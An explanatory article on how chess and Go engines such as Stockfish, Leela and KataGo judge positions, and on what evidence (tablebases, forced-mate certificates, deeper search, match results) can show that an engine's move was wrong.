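# Deeper search as the reference for judging chess and Go engine moves

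## How chess and Go engines judge a position

A chess or Go engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move and a number for how well each side stands. The best engines have been far stronger than any human for years. Players who use engines to review games and prepare openings treat the number as the true value of the position, and so do commentators who show it on screen during broadcasts.

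That works well enough when the player under review is human. When an engine chose the move, no person can tell from their own knowledge of the game whether it was a mistake. The usual check is to run the engine for longer, or to run a stronger one, and call the move wrong if the answer changes. How much to trust that verdict depends on what the extra computing adds. People who work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors face a similar problem, and two of their proposals, amplification and debate, closely resemble methods that game engines use.

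Most of the evidence comes from three open-source engines. Stockfish is the strongest chess engine in most competitions. Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short) began as a public effort to reproduce AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. KataGo applies similar methods to Go. Stockfish's developers have released version 19, and NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026), a log of test builds, dates the release commit to 5 September 2026. Leela's *Download Lc0* page listed v0.32.1 as the latest stable version in December 2025. In an April update, which Jung (2026) reposted as *Lc0 Status Update*, the team hoped for a new release "soon", so a newer version may be out by now. KataGo's training site offers the 1.18 series, which runs transformer networks, the architecture behind large language models.

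### The true value of a position

Suppose a game ends after three half-moves, or plies. White moves, Black replies, and White moves again. White can start with a quiet move or a sacrifice, and Black has two replies to each.

| White's first move | Black's reply | Results White can then choose from | Result if White chooses well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | Attack | win, loss | win |
| Quiet move | Defend | draw, loss | draw |
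| Sacrifice | Decline | win, win | win |
| Sacrifice | Accept | loss, loss | loss |

The value of the starting position can be found by working backwards. White makes the last move and takes the best result available, which gives the right-hand column. One step earlier, Black chooses the reply that is worst for White, so the quiet move leads to a draw and the sacrifice leads to a loss. White chooses first and plays the quiet move, so the starting position is a draw.

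This procedure, called minimax, works back from the finished games to the current position, assuming that one side always maximises the result and the other minimises it. It gives the position's true value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. In chess this value is a win, a draw or a loss, and in Go it also includes the margin in points. Half of the endings after the sacrifice are wins for White, compared with a quarter after the quiet move, but these proportions don't affect the values because Black will accept the sacrifice.

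The same procedure is hopeless for a real game. A chess player has 20 legal moves at the start and usually 30 or so later on. At 30 moves a turn, ten half-moves give about 6 × 10^14 sequences. Stockfish's developers reported that version 18 searches over 500 million positions per second on the highest-end hardware. At that speed, a plain enumeration of ten half-moves would take about two weeks. Enumerating twenty half-moves, or ten moves by each side, would take some 20 trillion years and barely get past the opening. Go has even more possibilities, since the first stone can go on any of the full board's 19 × 19 = 361 points, and the first ten half-moves allow around 3 × 10^25 sequences.

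Nobody has solved chess. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2022) reports that exact solutions exist only for endgames with at most seven pieces, which researchers have stored in databases called tablebases. In all other positions, an engine has to stop searching before the game ends and estimate the result.

### Evaluation and search

An engine judges a position using an evaluation and a search. The evaluation estimates how good a single position is. The search plays through future moves and replies, applies the evaluation to the positions it reaches, and uses those estimates to score the current position. A deep search can make up for a poor evaluation. For example, a function that only counts pieces doesn't account for a queen that is about to be captured, but searching two more half-moves reaches the position after the capture, where the count includes the loss. An engine with a very good evaluation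 can judge positions well with little search.

The backward step still has the form of minimax, but its inputs are now estimates instead of results, and minimax does not correct a bad estimate. If the evaluation is wrong about the position at the end of the critical line, the search passes that error up to the root.

### Alpha-beta search in Stockfish

Stockfish belongs to the older of the two families and uses alpha-beta search, which skips moves that cannot affect the result. In the toy game, suppose the search has already found that the quiet move gives a draw. It then examines the sacrifice, starting with Accept, and finds that White loses. Because Black can choose Accept, the sacrifice is worse for White than the quiet move whatever happens after Decline, so the search can skip Decline. The chosen move and its value are the same as in full minimax.

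An ordinary alpha-beta search gives a proper score for the best move but only upper bounds for its rivals, which matters for anyone grading moves. If the quiet move scores 0.00 and the sacrifice scores −0.50 after Accept, the search drops the sacrifice, having established only that it is worth −0.50 or less. It might be worth −5.00 if Black has a better reply. Stockfish's MultiPV setting makes it score several moves properly, but Stockfish's developers recommend leaving the setting at one because any higher value takes effort away from the search for the best move.

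Exact skipping alone does not let an engine search very deep, so engines also use shortcuts that are not guaranteed to give the correct result. Pruning drops moves that look poor, though a later, deeper pass may reconsider them. Reductions keep such moves but search them less deeply. Extensions search forcing moves, such as checks, more deeply. The engine searches the tree repeatedly, first to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and applies these rules on every pass.

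Pruning shrinks the search drastically. Stockfish's developers measure this with the effective branching factor, which is the number of nodes (positions examined) raised to the power 1/depth. For version 15.1 it falls to about 1.5 at high depths. At depth 50 that would come to about 640 million nodes, while the node count for a full tree with 30 moves a turn would have 74 digits. The engine discards more than nine moves in ten. The developers acknowledge that, as a result, Stockfish sometimes overlooks a short forced mate, such as a mate in five (nine half-moves), until it reaches a high depth, when plain minimax would have found it much earlier.

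An engine evaluates the position at the end of each line it searches. Stockfish kept a hand-written evaluation, built by experts from chess concepts, until August 2023. It now relies on a small neural network of a type called NNUE, whose inputs are basic facts such as where the pieces stand. A typical chess move changes only a few of these inputs, so the engine updates only part of the network's calculation. One evaluation takes less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor. Stockfish's developers trained the version 19 network on hundreds of billions of positions, after rescoring all of them with a strong Leela network. The two engines' judgements are therefore not independent, although their searches differ.

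### Monte Carlo tree search in Leela and KataGo

Leela and KataGo instead examine far fewer positions and do far more computation on each. Leela's strongest network is a 365 MB file, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks*, and it needs a graphics card to run at a useful speed. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page describes the network as a shared body with two outputs. One output, the policy network, gives every legal move a probability before any search. The other, the value network, estimates the game's result. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and which parts of the board each side will own.

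The search grows a tree one position at a time. Each simulation, or visit, starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree by a fixed rule until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position. The engine then works back up the path, adding the result to a running average for each move and switching between the two players' perspectives at each step. After the last simulation, the engine normally plays the move with the most visits. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from earlier Go programs, which finished each simulation by playing random moves to the end of the game. Leela uses the value network's estimate instead.

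Everything hangs on the rule for walking down. At each position the search picks the move with the largest

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the move)

Q is the move's average result so far. P is its prior, the probability the policy network assigns to it. The constant c sets how much weight exploration gets, and "total visits" counts visits to all the moves in that position. The second term is a bonus that starts in proportion to the prior and shrinks each time the move is visited.

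In this example, a position has three possible moves and 100 visits so far. Q runs from 0 (loss) to 1 (win), and c = 1. Move C has no visits and therefore no average yet, so its provisional value is 0.45.

| Move | Prior P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.55 | 0.60 × 10 / 71 = 0.08 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.39 | 30 | 0.52 | 0.39 × 10 / 31 = 0.13 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.01 × 10 / 1 = 0.10 | 0.55 |

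The search visits B next, even though A has the better average, because B has had fewer visits relative to its prior. If the averages don't change, C gets its first visit at around visit 240 and its second near visit 700. If the policy network had given C a prior of 0.30, C's bonus at this point would be 3.0, and in practice the search would have tried it within the first few visits.

A single visit to C calls the value network only once. If C is a strong sacrifice whose benefit appears a few moves later, the network may well still return 0.45. Suppose the follow-up also has a prior of 0.01 and looks equally unpromising. With these numbers, the search must visit C about 240 times before it first tries the follow-up, which takes nearly six million visits in total. Real engines reduce this problem slightly, for example because c usually grows slowly with the number of visits, but a line that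 needs two moves with very low priors is still far harder to find than a line that needs one.

Averaging also creates a lag. When alpha-beta search finds a refutation, the score of the refuted move drops at once to the value of that reply. In Monte Carlo tree search, the earlier, higher results stay in the average, so Q falls only as more simulations follow the refuting line. Q can be well above the minimax value when the move has few visits, but it gets close to that value with enough visits.

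Users can also run Leela without search. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lc0* describes two modes in version 0.32, one that plays the policy network's top choice and one that plays the move with the best value estimate. Researchers can therefore measure the network's contribution separately from that of the search.

### What the score means

Engines traditionally scored positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a score of +1.00 meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. Neural network evaluations no longer correspond directly to material, and Stockfish's developers redefined the scale so that +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning. A score of 0.00 means that both sides are equally likely to win and that a draw is almost certain.

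The chance of winning depends on who is playing. The developers fitted the published curves to games between two copies of Stockfish 15.1 from Fishtest, the project's volunteer testing network. Each side had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move. A score of +1.00 therefore means that Stockfish wins about half the time against an equally strong engine at that speed, and it doesn't predict how a club player would do. With perfect play, a position scored +1.00 is either won or drawn, or lost if the engine has badly misjudged it.

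Engines can also report the probabilities of a win, draw and loss directly. The expected score is the win probability plus half the draw probability. At +1.00, with losses negligible, that is 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75. The expected score doesn't distinguish a dead draw from a wild position with 30% wins, 40% draws and 30% losses. Both have an expected score of 0.50, but the difference matters to a player choosing between them.

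Leela has used the same convention as Stockfish by default since version 0.30, so a score of +1.00 means a 50% chance of a White win. Leela's probabilities come from its own value network and are adjusted for the assumed strength of the players. Equal scores from the two engines are therefore defined the same way but calibrated differently. Go engines mostly report a win probability and an expected margin. Late in the game, a one-point lead may have the same win probability as a thirty-point lead.

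Since version 16, a Stockfish score near 200.00 means that the search has found a forced line into a won tablebase position, and is not a probability. Each 0.01 below 200.00 stands for one half-move needed to reach that position, so a score of 199.50 means 50 half-moves.

### Depth, nodes and visits

Analysts often quote an engine's verdict with its depth, as in "at depth 30 the engine prefers the knight move". In Stockfish, depth is the number of the current pass of the search. Most lines stop far short of that depth, and some go well beyond it. A plain minimax search to depth 30, by contrast, would look at every sequence of 30 half-moves. The Stockfish developers' rule of thumb for a shallow analysis is depth 24 or one million nodes, which works out to an average of fewer than two moves examined at each half-move.

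Node counts measure work more accurately than depth does, but only within one version of one engine. Stockfish's documentation explains that when the engine adopted its neural network, its speed typically fell by about half but it became much stronger, so each node contributed more to its playing strength than before. Counts can't be compared between different engines. A Leela visit, for example, runs a position through a network of several hundred megabytes, while evaluating a Stockfish node takes less than a microsecond. Neither visits nor nodes can be converted into a depth.

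Even comparing searches by visits is misleading when the networks differ in size. KataGo's training site rates its networks at equal visits rather than equal time, which favors the larger, slower ones. A statement about "deeper search" is precise when it names the engine, version, network and amount of work. Most such statements in chess commentary name one or two of these.

### Elo

The Elo system uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict their scores, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A player has an expected score of 50% against an equally rated opponent and about 64% against one rated 100 points lower. Only the differences are meaningful, so ratings from separate pools of players, or from matches played at different speeds, cannot be compared.

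In the final of season 26 of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2024, Stockfish beat Leela with 31 wins, 17 losses and 52 draws. It scored 57 points out of 100, which is a lead of 49 Elo. The margin of error was also 49 Elo, according to Leela Chess Zero's record of the match, so a hundred games between the two best engines barely settled which was stronger. Draws make it hard to tell. Top engines draw nearly every game from balanced openings at longer time limits, so testers have to start them from lopsided positions to get decisive results. Stockfish's developers usually need tens of thousands of games to measure an improvement.

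Stockfish's developers rate version 19 up to 44 Elo points above version 18, which predicts a score of about 56%. When they removed the older hand-written evaluation, it was about 250 points weaker than the neural one. These figures can't be compared with human ratings, because that would require a person to get at least a few draws and wins against Stockfish. An Elo lead describes results over many games, so the lower-rated engine can still win individual games, as it did 17 times in the 2024 final.

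## What it means to call an engine's move wrong

Stockfish lost 17 games in that final. It may have started some of them in a losing position, because testers choose lopsided openings. In every other loss, it made at least one move that threw away a draw or a win, since perfect play from a drawn or won position never loses. The result doesn't show which moves those were. To find them, an analyst has to compare individual moves with a reference, and the meaning of "wrong" depends on which reference the analyst uses.

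### Two meanings of "wrong"

An outcome-changing error turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. Whether a move is such an error depends only on the rules of the game, even if nobody can work out the answer. No move can raise the true value of a player's position, because that value already assumes the best move. No move in a lost position is an outcome-changing error, because the result can't get worse.

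The other meaning is evaluation loss, which is how much worse a move scores than the best move according to some reference R:

loss_R(m) = V_R(best move) − V_R(m)

Here V_R(m) is the value that R gives to the position after move m, from the point of view of the player who played m. If R is Stockfish at depth 30 and it scores a knight move at +0.60 and the rook move actually played at +0.20, the rook move has a loss of 0.40. With a different R, both scores can change, and so can the best move.

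The two meanings coincide when R is perfect play and V_R is the result of the game. They can differ when R is the engine's own search. An engine that plays the move it scores highest always has a loss of zero by that search, even when the move gives up a win. A grader who wants to find mistakes therefore needs a different R, such as a longer search or a stronger engine.

The choice of R can reverse a verdict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of how language models evaluate chess positions, includes a position in which Black is in check. Stockfish put Black ahead by 637 centipawns at depth 12 and found a mate in eight for Black at depth 18. Two of the six models had returned scores as extreme as a forced mate, which were far too extreme by the depth-12 search but right by the depth-18 search. A third model scored the position as level, which was wrong by either search. Black had only one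 legal move here, but graders calculate evaluation loss from scores like these.

### Slower wins, small drops and traps

In 1935 Theodor Siers published a chess problem in which White can force mate in nine moves. According to the chess.com article *Stockfish and a forced-mate problem it cannot solve*, Stockfish took a few minutes to find a forced mate in 13 that starts with a rook capture. After a couple of hours it switched to the right first move, a quiet king move, but it expected the wrong continuation, which led to mate only on move 12.

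The rook capture is wrong as an answer to Siers's problem, but it would not be an error in a game, since White wins either way. Tablebases can store either the result of a position or the distance to mate. Haque used depth to mate, which counts the half-moves until mate when the winner plays to mate as soon as possible and the loser plays to delay it. The capture delays mate by up to eight half-moves but doesn't change the result.

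Suppose instead that a position is drawn, and an engine's move lowers its score from 0.00 to −0.40. If the position is still drawn, the move has an evaluation loss of 0.40 but does not change the outcome. Because the scores are fitted to games between fallible engines, the loss still indicates that the defence has become harder and the engine is more likely to go wrong later. Similarly, a Go player who is ahead by ten points and makes a safe move that gives up two of them has a smaller lead but is still winning.

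A much smaller drop can change the result. A chess position scored around +1.00 can be either won or drawn, so a drop from +1.05 to +0.95 may turn a win into a draw. No centipawn threshold separates errors that change the result from harmless ones.

Traps are harder to judge. Suppose White can choose between a safe move that leads to a certain draw and a trap that loses to one precise reply but wins against every other. With perfect play, the trap is an error that turns a draw into a loss. But if the opponent finds the right reply one time in five, the trap scores 0.8 on average and the safe move scores 0.5.

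Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022), in *Chess AI*, give a formula for the value of a move that covers both verdicts:

Q(s, a) = u(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The immediate result u is zero until the game ends. P is the probability that the opponent's reply to move a leads to position s′, and V(s′) is the value of the player's best move there. If the most damaging reply has probability 1, the formula becomes minimax and the trap is valued as a loss. If that reply has probability 0.2 and the reply that falls into the trap has probability 0.8, the trap is worth 0.8. Two people may agree about every variation but disagree about whether the trap is a mistake or a good try because they assume different opponents.

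### The oracle problem

Software testers call the difficulty of judging an engine the oracle problem. A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct, and the problem is obtaining one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates this with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Under the calendar's rule, 1900 was not a leap year, so a tester knows what the function should return.

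Most programs have no such rule. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the ground truth as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. A chess engine fits a description they quote from Weyuker, of "non-testable" programs that people wrote "in order to determine the answer in the first place".

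The rules of chess define the true value of every position, whereas many other programs lack a full statement of what they should do. But analysts don't have the computing power to work out that value, so they can test some parts of an engine exactly and other parts hardly at all. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, had AI agents write 34 chess engines. They could check move generation with perft, a count of all the legal move sequences of a given length (20, 400, 8,902 and so on from the opening position). An engine that misses a legal move will usually get the count wrong. They could also check mechanically that every game was legal, but they had only Elo ratings to judge the quality of the moves.

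For cases like this, Davis and Weyuker proposed a stand-in called the pseudo-oracle. A separate team writes a second program for the same task, perhaps in another language, and the tester gives both programs the same input. If the outputs differ, at least one program has a bug, but Yu and Guo (2023) point out in *Retromorphic Testing* that it could be either one. If the outputs agree, the programs may still share a fault. Some fault-tolerant systems run several versions and take a majority vote.

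Checking one engine with another uses the same idea, but a chess position often has several moves with the same true value, while ordinary software, such as a leap-year function, usually has one right answer for each input. Two engines can choose different moves and both be right, so a disagreement about the move doesn't prove that either made an error that changes the outcome.

The value of a second program also depends on how independent it is. Mughal and Bilal rank a separately developed reference above a comparison among existing programs, and they rank agreement among programs written by the same language model last. They say the ranking reflects what someone could cite to defend a verdict, and they did not measure error rates.

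### Ranking the grounds for a verdict

The same test ranks the available grounds for a verdict in chess and Go by what an analyst could point to in defending it.

| Ground | What it establishes | Does it identify the faulty move? | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | The true value of every legal move | Yes | Anyone with a program that knows the rules and enough computing power |
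| Certificate, such as a forced mate | A result that one side can force | Yes, if certificates cover both the move played and a better one | Anyone who knows the rules |
| Contradiction between the engine's own answers | At least one answer is wrong | Usually not | Anyone who can run the engine |
| Results of many games | Which option scores better between particular players | Only if the games start from the rival moves | Anyone who can repeat the match |
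| A different strong engine | A partly independent estimate | Only as a suspect | Anyone can repeat the search, but that doesn't confirm the verdict |
| The same engine searching longer | An estimate from more search with the same evaluation | Only as a suspect | Anyone can repeat the search, but that doesn't confirm the verdict |

An exact solution can be checked without trusting whoever computed it. If a tablebase stores the distance to mate, a checker can verify it one position at a time. A position won in nine half-moves must have a move to a position lost in eight. In a position lost in eight, every move must lead to a position the opponent wins in seven or fewer, and at least one must lead to a win in exactly seven.

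An outcome-changing error is a difference between what a position was worth before the move and what it was worth after, so an analyst has to prove both values to certify one. If the opponent can force mate after the move, the move loses, but it was an error only if another move would have avoided the loss.

A contradiction between an engine's own scores also proves an error. Swapping the colours and turning the board round does not change who is winning, so an engine that gives the two versions clearly different scores has misjudged at least one of them, though it may still have played a good move in both.

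Results of games are weaker evidence about any single move. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review of testing methods, notes that a statistical oracle cannot decide whether an individual test case passed or failed. An ordinary match between engines has this limitation. A tester can get round it by playing one set of games from the position after the suspect move and another from the position after its rival, but this is expensive. By the formula that Acher and Jézéquel give, the standard error of an Elo estimate from N games with a score of s is

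400 / (ln 10 · √(N · s(1 − s)))

For scores near 50%, the standard error after N games is about 347/√N Elo. To separate two moves that are 10 Elo apart by two standard errors, the tester would need nearly 10,000 games from each position, or fewer if some games are drawn. The result would also apply only to the players in the test. If they often fall for the trap in the earlier example, the trap will score higher.

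Short tests can greatly overestimate an engine's strength. The coding agents in the same study also rated their own engines, mostly from too few games played too fast, and their estimates were about 200 to 1,100 Elo too high.

If an engine loses with White and then with Black from the same starting position, this proves that it made an outcome-changing error in at least one of the two games, because a position cannot be lost for both sides. Anyone can check the two losses in the game records, but they don't show where the error occurred.

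The two engine-based grounds come last because they support an estimate only with more estimates. A different engine ranks above a longer run of the same engine because it may not share the first engine's misjudgements, while the longer run uses the same evaluation. This advantage is smaller than it looks for Stockfish and Leela, because Stockfish's developers trained its latest network on positions scored by Leela. The order can also reverse when the second engine is weak, since a longer run of the strong engine is then better evidence about its move, however independent the weak engine is.

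### Plaskett's puzzle

The Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created an endgame study around 1970. It became famous in 1987, when the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels. Several of the best players in the world failed to solve it. Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it during a break in a park.

White starts with two knight checks (1.Nf6+ and 2.Nh5+) and then a bishop check (3.Bc2+) that lets Black take the knight. White promotes a pawn to a queen and loses the queen too. With only a king, a bishop and one pawn left, White forces mate, although Black promotes two pawns to knights to try to stop it.

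Van Breukelen expected Black to answer White's pawn promotion by forking White's king and queen with a knight (4...Nf7+). Black can instead escape the mate by moving its own king to g4, though Maharaj and colleagues judge that White is still winning. Moving one black knight from g5 to h8 in the starting position fixes this flaw in the puzzle.

Maharaj and colleagues tested Stockfish 14 and Leela on the corrected version and on the position after White's first move.

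| Position | Leela | Stockfish 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | No mate found after 60 million nodes | Mate found after about 1.9 billion nodes |
| After 1.Nf6+ | Mate found after about 5.5 million nodes | Mate found after about 500 million nodes |

Leela's 60 million nodes and Stockfish's 500 million are not directly comparable because they come from different positions. After White's first move, Leela needs far fewer nodes than Stockfish. From the starting position, Leela failed even though the researchers roughly estimated that they had given it 34 times as much computing power relative to Stockfish as it gets in championship play.

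Leela's network gave the winning check a prior of 7.4%, which is not especially low, but the search devoted only 0.36% of its nodes, or about 216,000, to it. It devoted 92% to a knight capture that it scored lower than the check. The researchers attribute this partly to the capture's higher prior and partly to the network's prediction of how long the game will last. When every move seems to lose, Leela favours one that prolongs the game.

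Stockfish had trouble for a different reason. The bishop check on move three leaves White behind in material, so the engine probably placed it late in its list of moves and searched it less deeply. The mate is 29 half-moves long, but Stockfish reached a nominal depth of around 40 before finding it.

The certificate for this mate is a tree with one move for White in each position where it is White's turn, every legal reply for Black, and a checkmate at the end of every branch. Black has 14 turns in the longest lines. If Black had two legal replies each time, the tree would have at most 16,384 branches, and with three it would have at most about 4.8 million. A simple program that implements the rules could check either tree quickly. It would need no evaluation function and no information about whether Tal or a particular engine found the mate.

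The single line that an engine displays next to a mate score doesn't prove the mate, because it covers only one reply at each turn. Van Breukelen's original solution failed for the same reason. In *Plaskett's Chess Puzzle Solved in ~15 minutes*, a TalkChess forum thread, one user posted an engine's analysis of the uncorrected puzzle after the king move to g4. The engine had searched about 109 billion nodes and reported a mate in 52. The user believed it was a mate in 32. Both could be right, since a forced mate in 52 doesn't rule out a faster one.

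Proving that no faster mate exists takes more work, because the checker must also try all of White's alternatives. Composers of chess problems use special solvers for this. OzProblems' *Stockfish and a modern classic more-mover* (2018) reports that one of them, Popeye, took under eight minutes to solve Siers's mate in nine, which Stockfish 8 had failed to solve. Popeye can prove that a problem is sound. Stockfish keeps searching until someone stops it, and it cannot show that the mate it found is the shortest.

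Leela's preferred move in Plaskett's puzzle was to promote the pawn to a rook immediately. The certificate proves that the knight check wins, so Leela's estimate that it had a 4.9% chance of winning was badly wrong. The certificate doesn't prove that promoting to a rook fails to win. Stockfish's score of −4.28 for that move makes a hidden win very unlikely, but that judgment still rests on an engine's estimate.

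### Is deeper search the only reference?

An engine can be shown to be wrong without a deeper search, as in Plaskett's puzzle. Tal found the win decades before Stockfish 14 existed, and players far weaker than either can follow the proof. Small endgames have exact solutions against which an engine's moves can be checked, and contradictions among an engine's own judgements can expose a mistake without the help of a better player.

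Puzzles are unusual, however, because someone already knows the answer. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of AlphaZero players with different styles and counted a puzzle as solved if any of them found the solution. They call this measure an oracle that a real player could not use, since picking the successful player requires knowing the solution.

The claim holds up best for quiet moves, such as choosing which rook to put on an open file early in the game. Neither move wins anything by force, and the position has far too many pieces for a tablebase. Nobody can produce a certificate, the engine's answers may be perfectly consistent, and detecting a small difference by playing the moves out could take thousands of games. A forced win of a queen would be easier to judge, because a human can usually see that an extra queen is enough to win.

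For most quiet moves, the practical reference is a longer search by the same engine or a check by a different one. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) describes computer-generated positions in which Stockfish often needs a long search to settle on the best line, probably because they contain so many pieces. An analyst who stops that search early may get a different answer and see no sign that the search was too short.

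Repeating the search doesn't provide one either. When Maharaj and colleagues ran Stockfish on the original version of Plaskett's puzzle five times to depth 30, its score for the move it ranked first averaged −3.62, with a standard deviation of only 0.06. The winning check was not among its top five moves. At depth 39 the same engine put that check first, with an average score of +5.44.

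## Does searching longer bring the verdict closer to the truth?

In chess, a longer search usually corrects a shorter one, as it did in Plaskett's puzzle, and people who check moves with an engine expect this. But no theorem guarantees it for a search that stops before the end of the game, and in some artificial games deeper search leads to worse moves.

### What a longer search guarantees

A search is guaranteed to give the true value if it follows every line that matters to the end of the game. A search that stops earlier has no such guarantee, however deep it goes. If every line in a position lasts longer than 20 half-moves, even a complete search of the next 20 can't prove who is winning, because it still relies on estimates, as a search of 10 does. A search that prunes may also miss a refutation. The exception is a forced mate, which a search can prove without estimates.

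Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT, the most widely used version of Monte Carlo tree search, settles on the best move as the number of simulations grows without limit, according to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022). Coquelin and Munos later showed that in the worst case this takes time super-exponential in the depth of the tree, which is slower than enumerating the whole tree in exponential time.

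Leela and KataGo use a different rule from UCT's, but it also eventually tries every legal move with a nonzero prior. In the earlier example with two unlikely moves in a row, this took nearly six million visits. We therefore have to measure whether another hour of search improves a verdict.

### What each doubling buys

Ken Thompson made the first well-known measurements in 1982 by having versions of his chess machine Belle play each other at different search depths. Between three and nine plies, each extra ply added roughly 200 Elo, which corresponds to a score of about 76%. Junghanns and colleagues later found that versions searching one ply deeper scored between 70% and 80%, with little sign that the benefit was running out.

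Those matches stopped at nine plies and were fairly short. Heinz searched deeper in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, which used 17,150 games, most of them in seven matches where one side searched one ply deeper than the other. He was looking for evidence that the benefit of an extra ply shrinks with depth. A later reanalysis, *Self-play*, found that his data supported this with more confidence than he had claimed.

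Modern engines are easier to compare by nodes than by plies. A user in the TalkChess thread *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes* played Stockfish against itself, giving one side twice as many nodes per move.

| Nodes per move | Gain from doubling (Elo) | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 400 | 111 | 1.7% |
| 400 to 800 | 188 | 2.0% |
| 800 to 1,600 | 404 | 3.0% |
| 1,600 to 3,200 | 356 | 9.6% |
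| 3,200 to 6,400 | 302 | 17.0% |
| 6,400 to 12,800 | 272 | 20.5% |
| 12,800 to 25,600 | 231 | 23.6% |
| 25,600 to 51,200 | 201 | 30.7% |

Even the largest of these searches takes a small fraction of a second. The gain rises at first, peaks at around 1,000 nodes and then falls steadily. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which covers more than 110,000 games, shows the decline continuing until the curve is almost flat, although it includes only a few hundred games at the top setting of 256 million nodes.

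The Stockfish project's measurements, collected in *Useful data*, cover more realistic speeds. The developers matched version 17 against version 14 and gave the older version up to eight times as much time. They used one set of lopsided openings and one of more balanced openings.

| Version 17's time per game | Openings | Version 17's lead at equal time (Elo) | Its lead when version 14 has 8 times as long | Version 14's gain |
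|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s + 0.1 s a move | Lopsided | 165 | −18 | 183 |
| 10 s + 0.1 s a move | Balanced | 108 | −15 | 123 |
| 60 s + 0.6 s a move | Lopsided | 164 | 46 | 118 |
| 60 s + 0.6 s a move | Balanced | 72 | 7 | 64 |

Searching eight times as long means doubling the time three times, so from the lopsided openings Stockfish 14 gained about 61 Elo per doubling in the fast games and 39 in the slower ones. From the balanced openings, the gains were about 41 and 21. An older Stockfish gained 218 Elo from the same eightfold increase at 60 seconds, or about 73 per doubling, so the benefit has probably shrunk as the engine has improved.

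The same matches suggest that someone checking a move might do better to install a new version of Stockfish than to leave an old one running overnight. In the 60-second games, version 17 was still ahead of version 14 when version 14 had eight times as long. The developers estimate that version 14 would need about 16 times as long to draw level in those games, compared with about six times in the 10-second games.

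The quality of the analysis also depends on how many moves the engine has to score in the time available. In the developers' tests with 60-second games, Stockfish 15.1 lost 97 Elo when it scored two moves instead of one, and 235 when it scored five. At a fixed depth of 18, however, scoring five moves gained 64 Elo, because the engine did extra work to reach the same nominal depth. A grader who wants proper scores for several moves therefore needs much more time to keep the same quality.

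### Why a flat curve doesn't mean perfect play

Blass (2026) claims in a forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, that doubling an engine's speed used to add something like 70 Elo and now adds almost nothing for the top engines. The lopsided openings above show larger gains, at least for version 14, but the claim is plausible for balanced openings, where nearly every game is drawn. In the 60-second balanced match with eightfold odds, about 92% of the game pairs ended level.

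Elo depends only on game results, so if a longer search finds a better move in a drawn position and the game is still drawn, the rating doesn't change. Frequent draws also keep the Elo gap small even when one engine is fairly clearly stronger. Stockfish's developers call a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws a convincing win, but it comes to only about 60 Elo.

A flat curve may mean that the engine has few mistakes left to correct, or that a longer search repeats the mistakes of a shorter one. Matches between copies of one engine can't distinguish between these explanations, because a position that both copies misjudge in the same way gives neither an advantage.

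Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling*, reported that one of Leela's networks gained only 1 to 7 Elo per doubling of search above 400,000 nodes a move. Another user asked why Leela then still played badly in the Top Chess Engine Championship, where it usually searched more than 800,000 nodes a move. The network had nearly stopped improving with more search, but it was still well short of perfect play.

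### How often the preferred move still changes

Researchers have also counted how often an engine's first choice changes as it searches deeper. In 1997 Hyatt and Newborn ran the program Crafty to 14 plies on 347 positions and recorded every change from one ply to the next. Heinz (1999) repeated the experiment with his own program, DarkThought. He also recounted Crafty's changes from the original result file and got totals that differed from the published ones, as he notes in his detailed account, *Experimental Results*.

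Both programs still found a new best move in about 16% of searches at plies 11 to 14. DarkThought's rate fell to 13.7% at ply 14, but Heinz saw no conclusive trend. Between 30% and 50% of the new best moves were ones the program had never preferred at any earlier ply. The rest were moves it had preferred earlier and then dropped.

The rate depended on the kind of position. In the opening positions, Crafty's rate stayed around 20% up to ply 14, while DarkThought's fell to nearly 13% (*Experimental Results for the Opening Positions*). In late middlegames and endgames, both programs became noticeably steadier from ply 9 onwards (*Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions*).

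In 2005 a follow-up experiment had Crafty search as deep as 20 plies, including 4,500 opening positions searched to 18 plies. The additional data established the trend that Heinz couldn't. The chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and it fell faster in positions closer to the end of the game.

An engine's choices do settle down with longer search, but they don't necessarily become correct. Switching between two moves with the same true value doesn't change whether the choice is correct, and comparisons with solved endgames have found cases where further search replaced a correct first choice with a wrong one. Searching more nodes also tends to make an engine's answers on related positions more consistent with one another, but consistent answers can share an error.

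An engine's choice can stay the same over several depths and still be wrong. *Depth of Satisficing* (Regan, 2015) gives an example from the 2008 world championship match between Vladimir Kramnik and Viswanathan Anand. Kramnik captured on d4 with his knight, apparently expecting to come out a pawn ahead. Stockfish 6 ranked the capture first at every depth from 9 to 14. At depth 15 it found Anand's knight move five turns later, which makes a black pawn unstoppable. An analyst who stopped the search once its choice had held for five plies would have approved the move that lost Kramnik the game.

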